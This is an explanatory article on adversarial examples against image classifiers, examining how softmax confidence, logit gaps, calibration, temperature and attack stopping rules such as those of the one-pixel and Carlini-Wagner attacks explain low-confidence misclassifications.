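# Low-confidence adversarial misclassifications and what confidence scores reveal about classifier decision boundaries

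## Classifier scores, decision regions and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a score for every label on the list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform long sequences of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic until the network returns the right labels for a large set of example pictures. Such a network can do very well on ordinary photographs and still mislabel an adversarial example, which is a photograph that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The altered photograph usually looks the same to a person, but the classifier may give it a wrong label, such as "ostrich".

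Some of these failures come with oddly low scores. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, took 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and looked for a single pixel in each whose colour they could change so that AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, would give a different label. They report success on 16.04 per cent of the images, which is about two dozen pictures. In those cases the new class won with an average score of 22.91 per cent. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, write that changing one pixel can reliably cause high-confidence errors. A score of 23 per cent does not look like one. (On much smaller pictures Su and colleagues did get averages between 65 and 79 per cent.)

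A winning score of 23 per cent may be slightly above the score of the correct class, or it may be a hundred times the score of every other class. To tell these cases apart, one has to know where the scores come from. The number alone does not show that the network was close to undecided, that the altered picture lies only just outside the region of the correct label, or that a rule for rejecting low scores would have caught the error.

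### From pixels to a label

A colour picture reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue. The network transforms this list layer by layer and ends with one raw score for each class. The raw score is the logit, written z. It can be positive or negative and has no natural unit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

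p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

The label is the class with the largest p, which is always the class with the largest z. The confidence is the p of that class.

A toy classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, might give a photograph of a cat the logits 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.48. Dividing each by the sum gives 70.5 per cent for cat, 25.9 for dog and 3.5 for truck, so the classifier labels the photograph "cat" with a confidence of 70.5 per cent.

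Logits of 12, 11 and 9 would have given the same percentages, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits, called the logit gap, equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here the gap between cat and dog is 1, and 70.5 is about e (2.72) times 25.9. The logit gap between the highest-scoring class and the runner-up is also called the logit margin.

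Now suppose that somebody alters the photograph little by little, so that the logit for cat falls and the logit for dog rises.

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | cat |
| Altered, at the tie | 1.45, 1.45, −1.0 | 47.9%, 47.9%, 4.1% | cat and dog tie |
| Altered slightly more | 1.4, 1.5, −1.0 | 45.5%, 50.3%, 4.1% | dog |

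The label changes all at once, though the scores move smoothly.

The softmax formula does not guarantee that a label given with 70 per cent confidence has a 70 per cent chance of being right. That depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the labels it gives with about 70 per cent confidence are right. Researchers normally test this on ordinary pictures. A classifier could pass the test perfectly and its confidence would still be no guide to its accuracy on attacked pictures, because the attacker keeps only the ones that it gets wrong. Among successful adversarial examples, the proportion of right labels is zero at every level of confidence, so the 22.91 per cent for AlexNet is not a 23 per cent chance that the new label is correct.

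### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the evidence in this area comes from two image datasets, which differ enough that a score on one does not carry over to the other.

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, so neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks.

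ImageNet is far larger. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 14,197,122 pictures in the full collection, under 21,841 headings. Research on classifiers mostly uses the subset from an annual competition, which from 2012 to 2014 had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Each picture has one correct label. The classes include 120 dog breeds, 90 of which replaced other classes in 2012. A classifier may therefore split its probability among several terrier breeds when given an unaltered photograph of a terrier, and a "wrong class" on ImageNet can be anything from a similar breed to a piece of furniture.

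The minimum winning score also depends on the number of classes. The winning class must score above an equal share, which is 10 per cent for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A confidence of 23 per cent is therefore a weak win on CIFAR-10, at about 2.3 times an equal share, but about 230 times an equal share on ImageNet.

### Images as points, and the size of a change

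Much of what follows treats a picture as a point in space. A point on a map needs two numbers, and a picture needs one for each colour value of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of these numbers, and Krizhevsky's data files store each picture as one byte for the label followed by 1,024 red values, 1,024 green and 1,024 blue. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Distance and direction in such a space follow the same formulas as on a map.

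A classifier divides this space into decision regions. The decision region of "cat" is the set of all inputs that the classifier labels "cat", including many that don't look like anything recognizable. Decision boundaries separate the regions. The boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where the two classes tie for the highest score, meaning that z_i = z_j and no other logit is higher. If cat and truck tie while dog scores above both, the picture lies inside the dog region and the tie has no effect on the label. At a boundary, each of the tied classes has a confidence of at most 50 per cent, and less whenever other classes take a share, as truck does in the table above.

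The input margin is the distance from a picture to the nearest boundary. It differs from the logit margin, which anyone who can see the logits can calculate by subtraction. Finding the input margin requires searching the space of pictures, and an exact search is infeasible for deep networks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) uses an adversarial attack instead. The distance it finds is an upper bound, because the attack may have missed a closer boundary.

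There are three common ways to measure the distance between the original picture and the altered one. The change, written δ, is the list of differences between the two.

- The L0 norm counts the entries of δ that are not zero.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single entry.

L0, L2 and L-infinity can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. In a 224 by 224 colour picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes three values, so L0 is 3 (or 1 if one counts pixels, as Su and colleagues do). L-infinity is 1, the largest value possible, and L2 is 1.73. Shifting all 150,528 values in the same picture by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, gives an L0 of 150,528 and an L-infinity of 0.004, but an L2 of 1.52, close to that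 of the first change. The one-pixel attack is therefore small only in the number of pixels it changes. In the ImageNet experiment, it changed the pixel by an average of 158 out of a possible 255 steps in each colour channel.

Some papers report an average instead of a length, which can also mislead. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) measure distortion as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel value. Their attacks on AlexNet average 0.0065, which is less than two steps out of 255. In an image with 150,528 values, the same change has an L2 norm of about 2.5. An input margin is hard to interpret without knowing the norm, the scale of the pixel values and whether the figure has been divided by the number of pixels.

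### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" and first reported the effect in deep image classifiers. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network give a wrong label. AlexNet labelled all the altered images they display as "ostrich". They suggested that such images occupy rare "pockets" that random sampling would seldom hit.

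*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), credits Biggio and co-authors with independently making the same discovery in the same year. It traces attacks on simple spam filters back to 2004.

Definitions have changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that causes the model to give the wrong output. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues is looser and includes any modified test input that causes an error, however large the change. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about decision boundaries. Neither definition sets a minimum confidence, so a wrong label counts as a successful attack whether its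 confidence is 17 per cent or 99 per cent.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen wrong class, as in the ostrich examples, whereas any wrong class is enough for an untargeted attack, such as the one-pixel attack on ImageNet.

They differ also in what they hold fixed, and for reading a confidence score this is the more important difference. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Szegedy and colleagues state the problem as follows, for a picture x, a change r and a chosen wrong label l:

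minimise the L2 norm of r, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f(x + r) is the label the classifier gives the altered picture, and the last condition ensures that the picture is still a valid image. They could not solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they used a numerical optimiser that tries to keep both the size of the change and the classifier's error on the chosen label small.

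In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker sets a maximum size for the change, say an L-infinity norm of 8/255, and tries to maximise the classifier's error within that limit. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack methods, describes fixed-budget attacks as maximising confidence in a wrong class, and minimum-norm attacks (its name for minimum-distance attacks) as looking for the closest adversarial example. An attack that finds the closest example ends next to a decision boundary, where the two leading classes have almost equal scores. A fixed-budget attack can go well past the boundary if the budget allows. The same photograph and classifier can therefore yield a wrong label at 51 per cent confidence or at 99 per cent, depending on the attack's objective.

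The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples against a network as it learns and train it to label them correctly. Researchers call the resulting model robust, though robustness is a matter of degree. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that the method was impractical at the time because each training step needed its own computationally intensive optimisation. Adversarial training has since become standard. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have remained effective against stronger attacks, but note that it requires more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The boundaries and confidence scores of robust models behave differently from those of ordinary networks.

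An analyst who sees an adversarial image misclassified with 17, 23 or 51 per cent confidence can first read the scores for every class and find out when the attack stopped. The analyst can then measure how far the original image was from the decision boundary, identify the class on the other side, and test how fast confidence rises as the image moves further into that class's region. The next step is to map the surrounding regions. Only after these checks is it worth weighing explanations for why the boundary was so close and deciding whether a confidence threshold would have given any protection.

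## Reading the scores: a near-tie, a spread-out output or a clear win

A classifier gives a picture one score for each class, and these scores form the picture's score vector. The two largest scores are the first to check, because the label changes when they swap places. Their ratio determines the logit gap.

### The logit gap and the limit of one half

Softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, so the sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. Let the winner have probability p1 and logit z1, and the runner-up p2 and z2. Then

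p1 / p2 = exp(z1) / exp(z2) = exp(z1 − z2)

and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

z1 − z2 = ln(p1 / p2)

An analyst can therefore work out the gap from two probabilities, without seeing the logits. Scores of 51 and 49 per cent give a gap of ln(51/49), or 0.04, while scores of 90 and 5 per cent give ln(18), or 2.89. Rounding matters when the scores are close. If 51 and 49 were rounded to whole numbers, the true gap could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.06.

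The limit of 1/2 for two classes that tie at a boundary extends to the winner's score just past it. If the gap is g, the runner-up has p1 × exp(−g), and since the two cannot add up to more than 1,

p1 ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

If the top two logits differ by 0.04, the winning class can have at most 51 per cent confidence. That limit rises to 52.5 per cent for a gap of 0.1, 73.1 per cent for a gap of 1 and 95.3 per cent for a gap of 3. Logits change continuously as the pixels change, so a picture that has barely crossed a boundary has a tiny gap and must have modest confidence. A wrong label at 99 per cent cannot come from such a picture, because it requires a gap of at least ln(99), or about 4.6. The number of pixel steps needed to reach that gap depends on how steeply the logits change.

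Modest confidence alone does not show that a picture is close to a decision boundary. The picture may have barely crossed one, or its top class may score well above every other class, with the remaining confidence spread thinly across many of them.

### Two kinds of low confidence

"Low confidence" can describe two different kinds of output. In a near-tie, the top two classes have almost equal probabilities, such as 51 and 49 per cent. In a spread-out output, the winner's probability is low because many classes share the rest. If the winner has 23 per cent and no rival has more than 5, it leads by at least ln(23/5), or 1.53, in log-probability. That is nearly forty times the lead at 51 against 49 per cent, so the spread-out output has the clearer winner despite its lower confidence.

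An output can also be both a near-tie and spread out. Suppose a network gives one breed of terrier 12 per cent, another 11.8 per cent, and divides the rest among dozens of other dogs. No class has a high score, and the gap between the top two is only 0.2 percentage points. A clear win is an output with a large gap between the top two scores. The top score is then usually high, but it may not be when there are many classes.

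Both classes in a near-tie can be wrong, so a narrow margin doesn't necessarily mean that the attack has only just pushed the picture out of its correct class. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) started with a photograph of an apple, which ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled correctly with 95 per cent confidence. They then altered it to raise the logits of two wrong classes together, keeping "radio" slightly ahead of the other.

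As the alteration to the picture was strengthened over three versions, the confidence in "radio" fell from 75 to 71 to 57 per cent, while the two leading logits rose from about 39 and 38 to about 523 and 522. The third class had a logit of about 14. No genuine picture in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52 in this network.

The 57 per cent score for "radio" reflects a near-tie between two classes that the attackers chose, and the logit for "apple" is more than 500 units lower. A reader who saw only "radio, 57 per cent" would probably think the network was wavering between radio and apple. Rounded logits are also a poor substitute for probabilities in a near-tie. Logits of 523 and 522 would give a gap of 1 and a confidence of 73 per cent, but the reported 57 per cent corresponds to a gap of ln(57/43), or 0.28.

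The adversarial pictures made by Ozbulak and colleagues are good evidence that low confidence is a poor measure of an attack's strength. The team also made pictures against VGG-16 and tested them on ResNet-50. As the two-class attack continued, ResNet-50 misclassified more of the pictures, while VGG-16's confidence stayed at about 60 per cent. The pictures are not evidence about what a barely visible change can do, because the team put no limit on the size of the change beyond requiring valid pixel values.

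Confidence is no more informative at the top of its range. The same team made three pictures that ResNet-50 labelled "radio" with a confidence of 1, although the winning logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, a gap of about 17 between the top two logits is enough to round the winner's probability to exactly 1, so beyond that gap you can only tell clear wins apart by their logits.

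### What a single winning score leaves open

Many reports of adversarial examples give only the winning score, p1. The range of possible scores for the runner-up then depends on p1 and the number of classes, K. The runner-up has at least an equal share of the remainder, (1 − p1) / (K − 1), and at most the smaller of p1 and 1 − p1. The limits for winning scores of 17, 23 and 51 per cent are as follows.

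| Winning score | Runner-up, 10 classes | Logit gap, 10 classes | Runner-up, 1,000 classes | Logit gap, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 9.2% to just under 17% | 0 to 0.61 | 0.08% to just under 17% | 0 to 5.32 |
| 23% | 8.6% to just under 23% | 0 to 0.99 | 0.08% to just under 23% | 0 to 5.70 |
| 51% | 5.4% to 49% | 0.04 to 2.24 | 0.05% to 49% | 0.04 to 6.95 |

On CIFAR-10, a top class with a score of 17 per cent can't be far ahead of the runner-up, because the other nine classes share the remaining 83 per cent. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same score could be part of a tie or could be 200 times the score of any other class. A top score of 51 per cent is a near-tie only if one other class holds most of the remaining 49 per cent.

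In the successful one-pixel attacks on AlexNet, the winning class had an average score of 22.91 per cent. Su and colleagues infer that the other 999 classes must have lower scores still, and that changing one pixel had therefore reduced the network's output to "a nearly uniform soft label distribution". The other classes must score lower, since the winning class by definition has the highest score, but it does not follow that the distribution is nearly uniform.

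The winning score for a single picture doesn't determine how the rest is divided among the other classes. If the winner has 22.91 per cent, the remaining 77.09 per cent could be divided equally among the other 999 classes, giving each about 0.08 per cent. Or the runner-up could have just under 22.91 per cent, making the output a near-tie.

Entropy measures how spread out the whole vector is. It is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all classes, and its exponential is the effective number of classes. This number is k when a network divides its probability equally among k classes and gives the others none, so it is 1 when a single class has all the probability.

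If the winning class scores 22.91 per cent, entropy is highest when the other 999 classes share the rest equally. The winner then contributes 0.338 and the others 5.525, for a total of 5.863. The exponential of this total, the effective number of classes, is about 352. Entropy is lowest when as few classes as possible hold the rest. Because no rival can score higher than the winner, this means three rivals just below 22.91 per cent and a fourth with the remaining 8.36 per cent. Entropy is then 1.558, and the effective number is 4.7.

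So the output could resemble a choice among five classes or among 352, but not a uniform choice among 1,000, because even in the most spread-out case the winner has 297 times the probability of each rival. "Nearly uniform" might fairly describe the 999 losing scores, but one would have to look at them to find out. Since 22.91 per cent is an average, individual pictures may have had quite different winning scores and limits.

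### Temperature changes the confidence and moves no boundary

It is natural to picture confidence as a kind of depth, with 52 per cent just inside a region and 88 per cent well within it. A simple operation shows what is wrong with this picture. Divide every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all classes j)

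Dividing every logit by the same positive T preserves ties and keeps the largest logit largest, so every picture keeps its label, and its distance to the nearest boundary stays the same because the boundaries don't move. The confidence, however, can change a great deal. If two classes hold nearly all the probability and their logits differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring class has 52.5 per cent at T = 1. At T = 0.05 the difference becomes 2, and that class has 88 per cent.

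*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising the temperature T always raises the entropy, except when all the classes are tied. As T grows without limit, the output approaches equal probabilities for every class, and as T approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1 unless another class ties with it. An analyst who has only the probabilities can still change the temperature by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

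Changing the temperature T can change which of two pictures has the higher confidence, even though it preserves the order of classes within each picture. Suppose one picture gives a near-tie of 51 per cent against 49, and another gives a spread-out output in which the top class has 23 per cent, fifteen others have 5 per cent each and one has 2. Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. This raises the top score in the near-tie only to 52 per cent, but raises the top score in the spread-out output from 23 to 58. The spread-out output is therefore the less confident error at T = 1 and the more confident one at T = 0.5, though neither label changes.

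### How well confidence matches accuracy on ordinary pictures

Developers usually use the temperature to improve calibration. In temperature scaling, they take labelled pictures that the network did not see in training and choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest overall likelihood. A fitted T above 1 means that the network was overconfident and its scores needed softening, while a T below 1 means that it was underconfident.

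Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made temperature scaling popular with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They measured expected calibration error by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, with fuller bins given more weight. Older, smaller networks did fairly well by this measure, but the deeper networks of the time were too confident. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, and from 5.48 to 1.86 per cent for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. Part of their explanation is that after a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, further training can still reduce the training loss by making the network more confident.

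The common assumption that neural networks are overconfident is no longer safe for current image models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found all three underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 per cent of the time with a calibration error of 9.4 per cent, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6 per cent. The study did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, which could be the networks' design, the much larger image collections used to pretrain them, or the training methods.

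Some medical classifiers show the same pattern. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an average fitted temperature of 0.62 for two networks that classify brain scans. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports about 0.25 for two networks that classify cervical cells and 0.40 for a third. The 0.25 value needs some caution because it was the lowest the search allowed and the calibration sets were small. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the best-fitting temperature is zero if a network makes no errors on its calibration set, which can happen by luck when the set is small.

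Some classifiers are still overconfident. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, fitted a temperature of 2.03 to a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Changing the temperature from 0.25 to 2.03 can greatly change the winning class's score. If two classes hold nearly all the probability and their logits differ by 1, the winner has 98 per cent at T = 0.25, 73 per cent at T = 1 and 62 per cent at T = 2.03.

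None of this makes a calibrated score trustworthy on unusual inputs. Hekler and colleagues also tested pictures with added noise, blur and other damage. At the two most severe levels, temperature scaling made EVA's calibration worse than no correction at all. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82 on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The networks' confidence in their wrong answers went up. That is what one should expect, since a temperature below 1 raises the winning score whether or not the winner is right. A developer who corrects an underconfident network in this way will raise its confidence on adversarial examples too, without making one of them easier or harder to find. (Networks trained to resist attacks have calibration habits of their own, which bear on how fast their confidence rises past a boundary.)

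### An ambiguous picture and an attacked one can have the same scores

Some near-ties are appropriate. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people disagree about what some of them show. Tao and colleagues include one that human annotators variously labelled cat, dog and bird. If half the annotators label an image "cat" and half label it "dog", scores of 50 per cent for each class accurately reflect that disagreement.

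Standard calibration treats the majority label as the only right answer, so it rewards high confidence even where people disagree. When Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to the full spread of human answers instead, the ResNet-50's temperature rose from 2.03 to 3.18, which means the usual correction had left the network overconfident on ambiguous pictures.

An attacker can produce the same 50–50 output by altering a photograph of an obvious cat until "dog" and "cat" score equally, even though people would still agree that the picture shows a cat. The scores can't distinguish the two cases, because softmax receives only the logits, and equal logits give equal probabilities regardless of the image that produced them.

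Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The classifier's output has high entropy, so a detector based on entropy would flag the digit even though nobody has tampered with it. Smith and Gal distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by too little relevant training data, and entropy combines the two.

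The second kind of doubt may not appear in the scores at all. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a softmax layer can learn intermediate scores for classes that overlap, but does not on its own become less confident far from the training data. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a set of digits that included deliberately ambiguous ones, then tested them on pictures of clothing. Entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. For the clothing, entropy could be anywhere from low to high, and it differed between networks trained on the same data.

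Smith and Gal suggested running a network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the runs disagree. The runs should return roughly the same split on an ambiguous digit but diverge on an input unlike the training data. This approach relies on the hypothesis that adversarial pictures lie away from natural ones. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) later found that measures of this kind of disagreement were worse at picking out adversarial pictures than measures that include ordinary ambiguity.

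Anyone who has both versions of the picture can do a much simpler check by comparing their scores. If the network gave the original 95 per cent for "cat" and gives the altered copy 50 per cent, the alteration produced the tie. If the original already scored 52 per cent against 46, it was close to a tie before the attack, which only had to shift the scores slightly.

### What a report of a misclassification should state

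A single winning score is too little to support any of these readings. A report of a low-confidence misclassification should include:

- the five highest scores, with class names, for the original picture and for the altered one, to at least a tenth of a per cent;
- the logit gap between the winner and the runner-up, and also between the winner and the original class if that is not the runner-up;
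- the number of classes;
- the temperature, even if it is 1, and the data used to fit it if it is not.

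## Checking when the attack stopped

Even a full list of scores does not show why the attack ended with those scores. An attack is a search, and its programmer chooses what the search should raise or lower and when it should stop. Those two choices largely determine the confidence in the wrong class. If the program stops at the first wrong label, we should expect a winning score near 50 per cent from almost any network. The same score would be more informative if the program had spent thousands of further steps trying to raise the wrong class's score and failed.

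### What the stopping rule does to the score

Suppose only two classes have any significant probability, and an attack alters a photograph in small, equal steps. The wrong class's logit starts 2 below the right class's, and each step raises it by 0.6 relative to the right class's. The final confidence score then depends on the rule for stopping the attack.

| Rule | Where the attack ends | Logit gap | Confidence in the wrong class |
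|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that alters the label | between steps 3 and 4 | just above 0 | just above 50% |
| Stop at the first step with a wrong label | step 4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Stop once the wrong class passes 90% | step 7 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Find the smallest change that gives a lead of 3 | between steps 8 and 9 | 3 | 95% |
| Use a fixed budget of 12 steps | step 12 | 5.2 | 99.5% |

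Every row uses the same photograph, classifier and direction of change, so the table shows only how much of a score can come from the program. The program that stops at the first wrong label ends at 60 per cent because it tests the label only once per step and overshoots the boundary a little. Minimum-distance attacks such as DeepFool are designed to leave almost no overshoot. In a real network the gap doesn't rise by equal amounts at each step. How steeply it rises is a property of the network and is worth measuring separately.

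### The Carlini and Wagner loss

One widely used attack makes the required lead an explicit setting. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, were testing a defence called defensive distillation, which had appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5. Their attack solves this problem for a change δ and a chosen wrong class t:

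minimise (L2 norm of δ)² + c × max( max over i≠t of z_i − z_t, −κ )

The logits are computed from the altered picture. The first term keeps the change small. The second term takes the largest logit among the other classes and subtracts the target class's logit. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, and κ, which is zero or more, is the margin by which the attacker wants the target's logit to exceed the largest other logit.

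If κ = 3, the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 6, then the difference is 2, and the optimiser can lower the total by shrinking it. At 8 against 6, the target already has the highest logit, but the difference of −2 is still above −3, so widening the lead can still lower the total. At 9 against 6, the difference reaches −3. At 10 against 6, it would be −4, but the outer maximum still returns −3. A lead above 3 would distort the picture more without lowering this term, so the search settles at a lead of 3. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, also gives the untargeted form. It replaces the difference with the logit of the original class minus the highest logit among the others.

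The search settles at κ only if c is large enough. If c is too small, the optimiser gets a lower loss by leaving the picture almost unchanged, so programs try several values of c. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) sets κ to 0, finds c by repeated halving for each input and allows at most 1,000 optimisation steps. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents another library, writes the second term as max(max over i≠t of z_i − z_t + κ, 0). This is the original term plus κ, so the same picture minimises both versions. The new term is conveniently zero exactly when the target leads every other class by at least κ, and the program looks for the smallest c that achieves this.

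With κ = 0, the attack's objective stops rewarding further changes once the top two classes tie. The attack therefore produces near-ties by design, and a confidence of 50 or 51 per cent in its output is no evidence of uncertainty in the network. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that such examples are fragile, since a slight further change may restore the original label.

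Some attackers need a wider lead because noise could push an example back across the boundary. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) attacks a detector of malicious network traffic, where packet timing picks up noise between attacker and victim. The attack therefore requires a logit 0.2 past the boundary, which gives 55 per cent confidence that the traffic is harmless. That paper writes the required lead as δ and uses κ for the weight that other papers call c, so a reported value of κ is worth checking against the formula. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) runs the attack with κ, here the required lead, at 0.01, 1 and infinity. In an ordinary softmax classifier, a lead of 0.01 gives the winning class at most 50.2 per cent confidence, and a lead of 1 gives it at most 73.1 per cent. When κ is infinite, only the penalty for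 distorting the picture limits the lead.

*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) notes that confidence rises with κ, and attackers do call the results of a large κ "high-confidence" examples. But κ fixes the lead, and with many classes a lead still leaves a wide range of confidence. If the winner leads by exactly κ among K classes, the usual upper limit for a logit gap applies, and the winner's probability is lowest when every rival ties for second place:

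1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−κ)) ≤ p_t ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−κ))

With a logit lead of κ = 5, the confidence score can be at most 99.3 per cent. The lowest possible score is 94.3 per cent with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but only 12.9 per cent with the thousand classes of ImageNet. To guarantee a score of at least 50 per cent, κ has to be at least ln(9), or 2.2, on CIFAR-10 and ln(999), or 6.9, on ImageNet. An adversarial ImageNet picture with a confidence of 17 per cent could therefore come from an attack that required a large lead and achieved it.

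### How the one-pixel attack searches

The one-pixel attack has no κ and doesn't use logits. "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" uses different stopping rules in different experiments, which makes it a rough natural experiment on how the rule affects confidence.

Su and colleagues describe each possible attack by five numbers, two for the position of the pixel and three for its new colour. The program starts with 400 random candidates and improves them by differential evolution, a search method that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. In each round, or generation, it makes 400 new candidates by the formula

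new candidate = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

where a, b and c are existing candidates picked at random. Each new candidate then competes with one existing candidate, and the program keeps whichever scores better. The search runs for at most 100 generations. Nothing limits how far the colour may move, so the attack spends a budget of one pixel and never tries to make the change smaller.

In the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the program keeps the candidate that gives the target class the higher probability. On ImageNet, it keeps the candidate that gives the true class the lower probability, regardless of how the probabilities of the other 999 classes change.

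A single pixel can have this much effect because its influence spreads. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su traced the change through each layer and found that it grows from a local disturbance into a global one and easily reaches the last layer, even in very deep networks.

### Two stopping rules on CIFAR-10

The first experiment used a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle. It has 300,000 test pictures, many of them rotated, clipped, blurred or dotted with bad pixels. Su and colleagues trained three networks, AllConv, NiN and VGG16, and picked 500 pictures at random for each. They attacked every picture nine times, once for each wrong class. A run could stop early when the probability assigned to the target class passed 90 per cent.

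They then repeated the experiments on the original CIFAR-10 test set, using 300 images for the targeted attacks. This time, each run stopped as soon as the classifier scored the target class above the original class.

| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, stop at 90%: successful targeted attempts | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Kaggle: pictures with at least one success | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
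| Kaggle: mean confidence of successes | 79.40% | 75.02% | 67.67% |
| Original, stop at overtaking: successful targeted attempts | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |
| Original: pictures with at least one success | 22.67% | 32.00% | 30.33% |
| Original: mean confidence of successes | 54.58% | 55.18% | 51.19% |

The confidence fell by 16 to 25 percentage points and ended just above 50 per cent on all three networks. A run should end near 50 per cent if it stops once the wrong class overtakes the true one and those two classes hold most of the probability. The final confidence is slightly higher because the search moves in jumps and overshoots. When Su and colleagues plotted individual Kaggle runs, the probability of the true class sometimes fell smoothly and sometimes dropped abruptly from one generation to the next.

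Jumps also explain how the 90 per cent rule can produce scores both above and below 90. The attack got one picture of a dog classified as each of the nine other classes, with roughly 100 per cent confidence each time. Other runs must have reached the 100-generation limit with the target class ranked first but still below 90 per cent, or the averages would be higher.

The Kaggle experiment offers some support for this reading. Su and colleagues also let the attack on AllConv change three pixels, with the same stopping rule. The share of successful attempts doubled, from 19.82 to 40.57 per cent, while the mean confidence hardly changed, from 79.40 to 79.17.

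The comparison between the two datasets is still a poor experiment. The original test set has different pictures, without Kaggle's blur and bad pixels. Su and colleagues also retrained the networks for the second run and altered two of them, removing a pooling layer from NiN and a normalisation step from AllConv. They attacked only pictures that the networks had labelled correctly, whereas on Kaggle they had attacked every picture and treated the network's own answer as the true label. They suggest that confidence was lower because the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner pictures, which made the networks harder to attack, but they don't mention the stopping rule.

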